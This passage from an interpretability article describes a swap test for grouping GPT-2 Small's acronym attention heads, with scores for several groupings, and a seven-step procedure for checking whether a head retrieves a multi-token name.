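The team therefore proposed a test that needs no ground truth. It swaps the QK circuits of two heads, then separately their OV circuits, and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. A grouping scores high, on a scale from −1 to 1, if heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them.

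| Grouping of the eight acronym heads | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | −0.18 |
| Research agent, average | −0.02 |
| Published groups | 0.16 |
| Research agent, best run | 0.30 |

This gives some independent support to the published groups, which separate the fuzzy previous-token heads, head 5.8 and the letter movers. The agent's best grouping scored higher, but it was the best of 15 attempts, and scores varied widely between runs. With only eight heads, moving one to another group could change the score substantially.

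The swap test is also uninformative when neither head affects the prediction much, because swapping them will then change little, whatever they do. This could matter here, because García-Carrasco and colleagues later found that GPT-2 Small could predict the third letter with only a fraction of the eight heads.

### How to test a claimed phrase-retrieval head

The following illustrative procedure combines the checks above for a head that might retrieve "Space Needle" as a whole, just before the model writes the name again. For simplicity, we assume that " Space", " Needle" and " Station" are single tokens.

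1. **Separate the prompts.** Select the head on one set of prompts and test it on another, with different names, wordings and layouts. Report the results for each layout as well as the average.
2. **Check the intervention.** Change the head's output before the model mixes it with the others, and confirm that the other heads in that layer still produce the same outputs. Use an average or a value from another prompt instead of zero.
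3. **Measure every token.** Record the logit difference or log-probability for both " Space" and " Needle". Compare the effect with that of heads in the same layer that have similar attention patterns.
4. **Test other tasks.** Include some that the model does well without retrieving a name. If they suffer as much, the head is probably important for more general reasons.
5. **Look for compensation.** Check whether other heads change their contributions when the head is missing, then remove the likely backups together with it.
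6. **Change what the head reads.** Run a matching prompt that contains "Space Station" and save the head's value vector at " Station". In the original prompt, use this vector in place of the one at " Needle", but only to compute the head's output just before " Space". Keep the attention weights fixed. Once " Space" is in the text, check whether " Station" has become more likely relative to " Needle".
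7. **Look at ordinary text.** Check where else the head is active and whether the same description still fits.

Step 6 is the most direct test of whether the head retrieves the whole name, because both names begin with " Space". The change must apply only before " Space". Otherwise, a token induction head could read the new vector one position later and copy " Station" by itself.
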